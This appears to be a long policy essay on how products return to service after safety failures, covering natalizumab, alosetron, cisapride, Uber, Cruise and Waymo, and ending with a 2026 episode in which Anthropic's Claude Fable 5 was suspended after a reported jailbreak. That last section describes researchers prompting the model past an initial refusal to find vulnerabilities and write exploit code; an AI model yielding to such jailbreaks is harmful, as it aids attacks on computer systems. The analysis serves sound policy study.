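As cases accumulated, researchers learned who was most at risk. Jones and Katz credit near-complete follow-up of patients with identifying two risk factors: treatment for more than two years and earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system. Researchers identified the third, antibodies to the JC virus, from blood samples. *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Bloomgren and colleagues, 2012) reports that samples taken from 54 patients before they developed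 PML all contained the antibodies. Only about 55 per cent of people with multiple sclerosis test positive, so chance cannot plausibly explain the result.

Bloomgren and colleagues combined reports from ordinary use, clinical studies and a Swedish registry, and counted 212 infections among 99,571 patients. Of the 212 infected patients, 46 had died, and 23 of the 58 survivors with available data were severely disabled. The researchers estimated the risk at 0.09 per 1,000 or less for patients without the antibodies, and at 11.1 per 1,000 for those with all three risk factors. All of the researchers worked for Biogen, according to MDedge's *Algorithm May Help Cut PML Risk With Natalizumab*.

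Biogen's 2026 guide gives more detailed estimates for patients who have the antibodies. The figures below are infections per 1,000 patients during the period shown. The three antibody-level columns cover patients who had not previously taken immunosuppressants.

| Time on natalizumab | Low antibody level | Medium level | High level | Earlier immunosuppressants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–12 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
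| Months 13–24 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Months 25–36 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| Months 61–72 | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The first two rows suggest that the 2006 estimate was about right, or slightly too high, for the two years it covered. The overall rate rose mainly because patients stayed on the drug longer than the trials had tested. An AI model returned to service could also prove riskier than estimated if its developer tested it on short tasks and customers then ran it for days.

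Doctors can now avoid most of the danger by choosing patients carefully. Glenn and colleagues write that treating only people who do not have the antibodies, and never acquire them, would virtually eliminate the risk. Patients need regular retesting, because in one study 10.9 per cent of those who began without antibodies developed them during treatment. Researchers have also used the TOUCH registry to study dosing. *Long-term effects of natalizumab on MRI activity and clinical outcomes* notes that a 2019 analysis found less PML among patients with longer gaps between infusions.

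It's less clear how many infections TOUCH has prevented. The US total reached 246 cases among 116,752 patients by August 2023, according to Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024). The rate rose to 2.2 per 1,000 by 2015 and then levelled off. The researchers, some of them from Biogen, linked the levelling off to better sorting of patients by risk. But this rate divides all infections since the drug's return by the number of people ever treated, so if it stays level while that number grows, people are still becoming infected.

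The US rate is well below the worldwide rate, as you would expect if TOUCH worked. But American patients may also differ in how long they take the drug or what they took before it, so these figures don't show whether TOUCH caused the lower rate. Jones and Katz ended their summary of the programme by asking whether it really helps.

### Why the FDA accepted a known danger

An earlier section compared *p* × *H*, the chance that a fault survived the repair multiplied by the harm it would do, with *B*, the benefit lost by waiting. For natalizumab, *p* was 1 because nobody had repaired the fault. The case for returning it depended entirely on the benefit being large and the harm affecting few patients. The FDA increased the benefit by limiting the drug to people whom other drugs had failed, and tried to reduce the harm through early detection.

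This reasoning is easier to defend in medicine than for many AI systems. The patient who risks PML may also avoid years of disability, and can refuse the drug after hearing the odds. If an AI agent destroys a stranger's files or helps someone attack a hospital, the victims may never have used it. Its users' informed consent would not justify exposing other people to that risk.

The balance can also change when better alternatives appear. Glenn and colleagues report that ocrelizumab, a newer multiple sclerosis drug, has similar benefits and a PML risk that is orders of magnitude lower. The argument the committee accepted in 2006 is now much weaker for patients with high antibody levels, but it may be stronger than before for patients without antibodies, since doctors can now identify them as low-risk.

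Regulators have kept the drug available. In December 2025 NICE, which decides which treatments Britain's health service should offer, recommended natalizumab (Tysabri) for more patients, according to the MS Society's *NICE rethink widens access to natalizumab (Tysabri and Tyruko)* (2025). The United States still requires a restricted programme for the drug twenty years after its return. In July 2026 the FDA changed the reporting timetable for Tyruko, a close copy of Tysabri made by Sandoz, to help it count infections accurately across all versions of the drug.

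### Alosetron: restrictions that ended

Alosetron (Lotronex) treats irritable bowel syndrome with diarrhoea. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2000 because of severe constipation and ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel receives too little blood (*Complications of 5-azacytidine*). The FDA allowed it back under restrictions in 2002.

The evidence against alosetron was fairly strong. A pooled analysis of trials, *Efficacy and safety of 5-hydroxytryptamine 3 receptor antagonists in irritable bowel syndrome*, found nine cases of ischaemic colitis among patients on the drug and none in the control groups. *Pharmacotherapy for Irritable Bowel Syndrome* puts the risk at about one in 800 patients. This is close to the 2006 estimate for natalizumab and PML, but irritable bowel syndrome does not cause the lasting disability that multiple sclerosis can, so a similar risk is harder to justify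 except when symptoms are severe. Current guidelines recommend alosetron only for women with severe symptoms after conventional treatment has failed.

The FDA ended the special programme in 2023 because studies of the drug in use had found it safer than first thought, according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*. By then the drug had been back on the market for 21 years. The good results came while its use was tightly restricted, so they don't show that it would be equally safe for everyone with the condition. The review calls for more research before doctors offer it to a wider group.

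### Cisapride: would a warning have been enough?

Programmes like TOUCH take up clinics' time and can keep patients from a useful drug. A stronger label would be much less of a burden. Cisapride, a heartburn drug sold in the United States from 1993, is a test of whether labels work. It could cause life-threatening heart rhythms in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines, including the antibiotic erythromycin. In June 1998 the FDA added these dangers to the boxed warning, and the manufacturer sent a letter to health professionals.

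*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley and colleagues, 2000) compared the year before the warning with the year after, using records from two managed care organisations and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The share of cisapride users who had a condition or prescription that should have ruled the drug out fell from 26 to 24 per cent in one organisation, from 30 to 28 per cent in the other, and from 60 to 58 per cent in Medicaid.

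After the warning, the share of cisapride users with a listed reason not to take the drug fell by about two percentage points. This comparison can't separate the warning's effect from other changes between the two years. It would also miss some of the benefit if doctors responded by prescribing less cisapride to everyone, since the number of unsuitable users could fall while their share stayed the same. Even so, most Medicaid patients on cisapride still had a listed reason not to take it.

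*Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* (2000) reported a larger effect. Dangerous overlaps between cisapride and other medicines fell by 30 per cent after the June 1998 warning and by 15 per cent after one in October 1995, while a warning in February 1995 had no significant effect. The two results may be compatible, because this analysis counted only conflicting medicines, while Smalley and colleagues also counted patients' illnesses. A pharmacist can spot two conflicting prescriptions more easily than a heart condition in a patient's medical history. Even a 30 per cent fall would leave most of the dangerous combinations in place.

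By the end of 1999, cisapride had been associated with 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms, including 80 deaths, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride* (2000). Janssen, the manufacturer, ended ordinary US sales in July 2000 but kept the drug available through a limited-access programme for eligible patients whom other treatments did not help. Cisapride came under this kind of control only after years of relabelling, whereas the FDA required it for natalizumab from the day that drug returned.

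An AI developer's usage policy resembles a drug label, because customers can ignore it. If an incident showed that customers were using a model for a dangerous purpose, a clearer policy would be a poor corrective action unless the developer also blocked that use.

### Whether restricted programmes meet their goals

Since 2008 the FDA has been able to require manufacturers to run formal safety programmes called Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies, and TOUCH became one in 2011. The main official review of how well these programmes work is *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), from the HHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the FDA's parent department. The review examined the FDA's own assessments of 49 programmes, grouped by their strictest requirement.

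| Strictest requirement | Met all goals | Did not | FDA could not tell | No finding recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on use, such as certified prescribers | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Communication with health professionals | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Printed guide for patients | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |

Only one of the 19 programmes for the riskiest drugs had met all its goals. The programmes may have worked better than this suggests, because missing a single goal was enough to fail and many goals concern knowledge. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Document* (2023) for Tyruko, for instance, lists informing people about PML as its first goal. Patients knew too little about the risks in 14 of the 21 programmes that fell short, and prescribers did in 12. A programme could still keep a drug from people who shouldn't take it even if patients did badly in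 a survey about the drug.

The 17 programmes that the FDA could not judge are more worrying. Manufacturers assess their own programmes, and 23 of the 49 assessments left out information the FDA had asked for. The FDA had no power to penalise those omissions. It had also found 22 weaknesses in earlier assessments, and 19 of them were still there in the next. TOUCH has an advantage here because a centre that doesn't return its checklists risks losing its supply.

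The HHS Office of Inspector General later examined two programmes for opioid painkillers. *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* reported that poor data had again made it hard for the FDA to determine whether the programmes worked. In March 2025 the office marked as implemented its 2013 recommendation that the FDA seek the power to enforce its requests for information. This means the FDA had asked for the power, but Congress may not have granted it.

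By the end of 2011 the FDA had also evaluated the controls on use for only one of the 32 drugs that had them, although the law required at least one evaluation a year. FDA and industry representatives said they had no figures on how people used that drug, the acne treatment isotretinoin, before its programme of controls began, and could not separate the programme's effects from those of other changes. To find out whether restrictions on a returned product work, a regulator needs to record how people used it before the restrictions start.

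## Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo after serious failures

A driverless car resembles an AI agent more than an airliner or a drug does, because software chooses its actions and the developer can update a whole fleet at once. Three American companies have had to stop some or all of their driving after a failure. Uber stopped after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise stopped after a robotaxi dragged an injured woman along a street in 2023. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in November 2026 after its cars had repeatedly entered closed lanes, though the latest incidents injured nobody.

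### Uber's return to testing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 40 miles an hour, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber stopped its tests in every city, and eight days later Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state.

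Uber first put its cars back on the road with people driving them. On 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash, it resumed self-driving tests in Pittsburgh with authorisation from Pennsylvania's transport department. Uber limited the cars to a loop of about a mile between two company offices, at no more than 25 miles an hour, and did not run them at night or in wet weather. Each car had two employees in the front seats. Uber also left on the Volvo's own emergency braking, which it had previously disabled whenever its software was driving.

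These limits made a serious crash much less likely, since a pedestrian hit at 25 miles an hour has a far better chance of surviving than one hit at 40. But driving slowly in daylight and dry weather could provide little evidence about the conditions in which Herzberg died. Uber needed other evidence, such as tests on a closed track, before its cars drove faster or after dark.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its accident report in November 2019, eleven months after Uber returned to the road. The board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but had never identified her as a pedestrian. The software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her earlier movements with each change, so it could not predict her path. When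 it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms.

According to the NTSB, the immediate cause was the employee looking at her phone. The board traced that lapse to Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one and whose managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown inattentive operators. The company also had no adequate process for assessing risks. The board blamed all of this on a poor safety culture, and it also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight.

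The NTSB's preliminary report in May 2018 described the detection failure and the disabled brakes, so Uber and Pennsylvania knew the main technical facts before testing resumed. Uber also dealt with part of the organisational fault by restoring the second crew member. The rest took longer, and the board's final report recommended that Uber complete a safety management system, which the FAA later required of Boeing too. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, before reaching the last stage of its return, which was to put a car into service without a human driver.

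### The Cruise crash and the missing footage

Cruise, which General Motors owned, had got further than Uber. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand driverless operations in San Francisco. Later that month a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

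The suspension followed a crash on 2 October 2023, when a human-driven car hit a woman on a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

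Cruise representatives met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day and showed them video from the car's cameras. According to the DMV, the footage ended at the first stop and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The department learned this from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the complete video.

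The DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run a commercial driverless service eleven days after receiving the footage. It did so because it considered the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The attempt to pull over suggested that the cars might not respond properly when a crash involved a pedestrian, and the misrepresentation made it harder for the department to assess the cars in time.

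Although the crash had not involved a test car, the California DMV (2023) also suspended Cruise's permit for testing cars without a driver, because the behaviour raised doubts about the test cars. KQED reported that the utilities commission then suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers. Cruise could still test its cars in California with a safety driver.

### What Cruise had to prove to return

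Under the order, Cruise had to stay off the road until it showed the DMV that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies" behind the suspension. The California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* was slightly more explicit about the department's role, allowing a company to resume only once the DMV had verified the correction and lifted the suspension. The equivalent rule for test permits, *Reinstatement of Testing Permit*, was a single sentence to the same effect.

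The DMV attached a form with a sentence requesting reinstatement of the permit and, below it, spaces for a representative's printed name, a signature and the date. It did not require a root cause, a description of the repair or any test results.

The form was probably only the first step in the process. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the department had given Cruise the steps to apply for reinstatement and would approve nothing until the company had met the requirements "to the department's satisfaction". The suspension had no time limit. The department could therefore have demanded a lot of evidence, but neither the order nor the regulation specified how much or what kind.

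Airlines with a grounded Boeing 737 MAX could work through a list of requirements published by the FAA. Cruise knew which behaviour the DMV considered unsafe but had no published standard for showing that its cars had improved. It was even less clear how a company could correct a failure like withholding information. A software update could not do that, and the rules did not mention a change of managers, an outside audit or a period of supervised reporting.

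Cruise could challenge the suspension at a hearing. It had five days to request one about the commercial permit, and the DMV then had to hold it within 21 days. Requesting a hearing would not have lifted the suspension in the meantime.

### The repair and the outside review

Cruise fixed the technical fault quickly. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars by notifying the federal road safety regulator of a defect and updating the software. Engineers from Exponent, a consultancy Cruise had hired, later explained that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, as it was programmed to do. After the update, a car would stay where it was in a crash like the one in October.

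In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles without a driver. When the DMV suspended it, Cruise defended itself with that record, claiming its cars were "safer than a human benchmark in dense, urban environments", as quoted in Government Fleet. Even if that was true, an average over so few miles could not show how the cars would behave in such a rare situation.

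Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. The firm interviewed 88 people and collected more than 200,000 documents. In a report that Cruise published in January 2024, it found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October. Staff had planned to play the full video without explaining what it showed. Poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it clearly, and no one at Cruise mentioned the dragging. In the first hours after the crash, managers had concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for all of it.

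Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive. Cruise had chosen and paid the firm, so that conclusion carries less weight than the facts in the report that count against Cruise. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, which is hard to reconcile with a mere failure to communicate.

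| Date | Authority | What Cruise had done | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Withheld details of the crash from the commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | Left the dragging out of crash reports | $1.5 million, and at least two years of extra reporting |
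| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors in northern California | Filed a false report to influence an investigation | $500,000, and a three-year agreement deferring prosecution |

The reporting duties and the deferred prosecution suited the problem better than the fines did, because they gave outsiders time to see whether Cruise had become more candid. NHTSA required regular meetings and a plan for improving compliance, and prosecutors could revive the criminal case if Cruise broke its agreement. The FAA's weekly meetings with Boeing similarly built up a record of how Boeing's factories worked.

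### From human drivers to closure

Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped running driverless cars across the United States, and in November it stopped supervised driving too. Its chief executive and co-founder, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month. In December the company dismissed nine senior people, including its chief operating officer and the heads of its legal and government affairs teams, and cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff. It appointed a chief safety officer in February 2024 and a new chief executive in June.

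Cruise resumed driving in Phoenix in April 2024, with human drivers gathering map data. In May the cars there began driving themselves with a safety driver on board, and Dallas and Houston followed in June. In September the company returned to the San Francisco area, in Sunnyvale and Mountain View, again starting with human drivers. It planned to start supervised tests there later in the autumn.

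Cruise was returning in stages, but it had chosen the cities and the stages itself. The DMV's suspension did not cover driving with a human in control, so none of these steps needed the department's approval. Cruise still faced the difficult step of persuading the department that the cars were safe without a driver and that it could trust what the company said.

Cruise never reached that gate. On 10 December 2024 General Motors (GM) announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business and move the technical work into driver assistance for its own cars. It cited the time and money needed to expand the service, and growing competition. By then GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. A California State Assembly paper from 2026 still lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its commercial permit and its driverless testing permit.

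### California's revised rules

The California DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, but the regulation it later used against the company dealt only with suspending or revoking permits. Under rules approved on 28 April 2026, the department can also limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Uber accepted capability restrictions of this kind in Pittsburgh, but the DMV can now impose them.

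Companies must also earn wider permission in stages, testing with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to run a commercial service. For a car, each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles, which is far too few to measure the risk of rare fatal crashes. Companies must also present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that their vehicles and operations are safe.

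The California DMV's adopted rules for commercial services require the safety case to cover risks from the AI itself, faulty equipment, cyberattacks and the way the company runs its fleet. The DMV can request the safety case after an incident as well as when a company applies for a permit, and may bring in outside experts to review it. These powers could strengthen the evidence for a return to service. But outside review is optional, and companies submit a description of how their evidence supports the case instead of all the evidence. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full material may be highly technical and voluminous.

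The statement also records that, after public comment, the DMV dropped a proposal to require companies to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. Companies had objected that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome. The DMV now relies on its power to request information about specific incidents. That power is useful once the DMV knows about an incident, but less so if the company has left out an important fact.

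Each car must have a recorder that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. In the Cruise case, the dragging happened after the collision, so a company could meet this minimum without preserving a record of what Cruise left out. To cover such a case, the rule would also need to require data until the car had stopped for good and someone had checked the people around it.

The grounds for losing a permit are still broad. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech notes that the DMV may revoke one over an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard", and that the rules do not define unreasonable risk. The department can therefore respond quickly to failures nobody foresaw, but companies still cannot predict what will lead to losing a permit.

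### Waymo's freeway ban

The DMV soon used its wider powers on Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In May 2026 Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways after its cars had entered construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo's June recall filing described more than a dozen such entries. The company returned to freeways in late July after updating its software and other measures.

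The repair did not work. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the "recurring incursions" were an imminent hazard because workers, vehicles and equipment were present. The spokesperson said the incursions had continued despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries.

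Each entry into a closed lane was a precursor event, a less serious failure of the same kind as a serious accident, because another car making the same mistake could hit a road worker. The DMV treated repeated entries as sufficient grounds to act, so it could act before that happened. With Cruise, it had asked for a smaller fleet after the collision with the fire engine, but it suspended the permits only after a pedestrian had been badly hurt.

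The ban also shows why a promised software fix is a weak main basis for a return. A few months of freeway driving after July revealed that the fault, or one very like it, was still there. Stricter conditions might have required tests against many kinds of lane closure, then a period on freeways with safety drivers, before passengers returned. Automatically suspending permission again after a set event, such as a single confirmed entry into a work zone, would then have removed any need to argue about how many entries were too many.

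To return to California freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will review the corrective measures and keep the ban if it finds remaining deficiencies or if new information points to a continuing hazard.

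These conditions are more specific than the ones Cruise faced, because they name the situations in which the cars must perform. The corrections must also be "effective", whereas Cruise's had to be "appropriate", which could be read as a judgement on effort. But the public conditions don't set a pass mark or a number of test encounters, or require an outside laboratory. The DMV has not given a date for its decision.

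Waymo extended the pause to every other area where it offered freeway rides. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California had no authority over the other states, so the wider pause was Waymo's choice. It was sensible because cars running the same software would encounter the same kind of roadworks in Arizona.

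Waymo issued another recall later in November, covering 4,488 cars, after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported on 28 November that the company had no final fix and that its cars remained off the freeways. The California rule in force when Cruise lost its permits let the DMV suspend cars from all roads if their driving technology was under an open federal recall, on that basis alone. The DMV allowed Waymo's city service to continue.

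### What concealment cost Cruise

The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, far less than General Motors had spent. Losing its credibility hurt Cruise more. A developer usually has the best evidence about its product, including recordings, test results and the engineers who understand them. But the DMV had learned about the dragging from another agency, so it had good reason to question anything Cruise later told it about the repair.

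If no footage had been missing, Cruise would have had a reasonable case for a narrower restriction. A human driver had caused the initial collision, the software fault was identifiable, and an update was ready about five weeks after the crash. Cruise could have offered to stop driverless service until the DMV had tested that update. Instead, it also had to answer for its managers, its legal advice and the way it reported crashes, and improvements in those areas take far longer to demonstrate than a software fix.

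Concealment does not fully explain Cruise's failure. The DMV could have suspended the company for unsafe cars alone, and might have done so even after full disclosure. General Motors was also spending heavily on robotaxis and gave commercial reasons for leaving the business. Cruise resumed testing with safety drivers about seven months after its crash, sooner than Uber, which took nine months after its fatal crash. Cruise's delay came at the next stage, when a regulator had to trust the cars with no one behind the wheel.

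About 900 Cruise employees lost their jobs within three months, including people who had not taken part in the meetings, and the company spent much of the following year responding to investigations of its disclosures. An AI developer would face a similar problem if it gave a regulator a transcript that ended before its agent's most harmful action. Someone with independent access to the logs would then have to confirm even an accurate account of the repair.

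### What a partial restriction allows

Waymo was still providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets after the freeway ban. Trips that would have used a freeway now take longer, but passengers kept most of the benefit. Waymo claims its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that is roughly right, taking them all off the road would have moved many people into more dangerous cars. The freeway ban avoids that while removing Waymo's cars from the places where the DMV had identified the hazard.

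A company that keeps operating keeps its staff, its income and a flow of new data. This reduces the pressure to bring back the restricted use too early, though it may make the repair less urgent. City driving cannot show that the freeway fault has gone, but Waymo can gather more relevant evidence because it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. They can take over before a car enters a closure, and each time they do, the company learns that the repair is incomplete, without a road crew being endangered.

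Cruise had a version of this option too, because it kept its permit for testing with a safety driver. But it had no driverless service left in California to show that it could operate reliably and report honestly. Waymo can build that kind of record during its restriction, and the DMV can check the company's reports against those of police, road crews and passengers.

A partial restriction works only if it covers the uses that the fault makes unsafe. City streets have roadworks and emergency vehicles too, so the freeway ban rests on a judgement that Waymo's cars handle these hazards better at lower speeds, or at least do less harm when they fail. The regulator needs honest incident reports from the whole service to check that judgement. The equivalent for an AI agent might be to block its access to outside computer systems but still let it answer questions and draft documents. The developer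 would often be the first to know if the agent then misbehaved in the permitted uses, and the restriction would have to be widened.

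## Claude Fable 5: a model suspended by government order and restored within three weeks

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order was a partial restriction, like Waymo's freeway ban, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Officials were reacting to a reported jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and they feared that attackers would use Fable 5 to break into computer systems. Neither the government nor Anthropic reported an actual attack. Fable 5 returned nineteen days later with a new safeguard.

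| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | A few approved organisations |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department issued its order | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | The department exempted certain partners | No customers | Selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The department withdrew the controls | No customers | Selected US organisations |
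| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public | Selected organisations |

### One model with two levels of protection

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the episode. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general release with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous.

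These safeguards did well, but not perfectly, in tests before the release. SC Media reported that a public contest with about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and only two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic said at launch that probably no model could resist every jailbreak. More reports were therefore likely, but the company and the government had not agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be before the model would be taken out of service.

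### Three days from release to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury secretary about it, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, to help review the findings. The NSA replied that it believed users could remove Fable 5's guardrails.

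The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of 12 June. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. The order arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

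The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relied on a copy that Bloomberg News had seen.

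Before this order, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had also said in three published opinions since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. Export law was also poorly suited to the danger, because it let the government restrict users by nationality, while a jailbreak works just as well for American criminals as for foreign ones.

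Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could switch to an older one. But the organisations using Mythos 5 to protect their systems lost the tool Anthropic considered the strongest of its kind.

### How much did the jailbreak unlock?

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. It reported that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. It concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work. Its first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. The company mentioned the exploit code only in the fuller account on 30 June.

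Many outside specialists agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised on international export controls, read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she said the researchers had asked the models to review open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, and the researchers needed a manual process of several steps to get scripts for testing patches. She considered this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Dozens of specialists signed an open letter that made similar points and noted that the government had left a comparable OpenAI model unrestricted.

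Officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official also complained that the company had not taken the request seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic disputed parts of the official's account, including a claim that Amodei had been unreachable.

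If Sacks is right, the government objected to the developer as well as the model, as California did with Cruise, so a better safeguard alone would not resolve the complaint.

The government may also have had another motive. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to a fear that China had gained access to Mythos. That would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the jailbreak did not involve, and why it targeted foreigners. The repair Anthropic later described would not have addressed this danger.

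Anthropic's caution about Mythos 5 offers some support for the government's order. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that the company had decided Mythos 5 was too risky for general release. If users could easily remove Fable 5's safeguards, the public would in effect have Mythos 5.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers little they didn't already have, but it can't show what a more persistent attacker might have obtained with the same method. The NSA reportedly believed that the guardrails could be removed, but the government released no test results that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

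Anthropic also objected that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new model releases. Evidence from CNAS makes this plausible. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The US government did not use export controls against GPT-5.5, even though this jailbreak was broader than the bypass Amazon reported. Anthropic does, however, consider GPT-5.5 less capable than Fable 5.

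Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had told it of a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. That is weaker evidence than a search that found no harm. Before Tysabri returned to the market, Biogen went back through its trial records for infections it might have missed. Anthropic could have run a similar search, because the model had been public for only three days and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. *Redeploying Fable 5* does not mention such a search.

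### The partial return of Mythos 5

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement. Anthropic then restored the model to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

This sequence makes sense when the danger is deliberate misuse. An organisation with systems to protect is unlikely to turn the model against others, and the government can identify it. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended much more on the classifiers.

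### The new classifier and its cost

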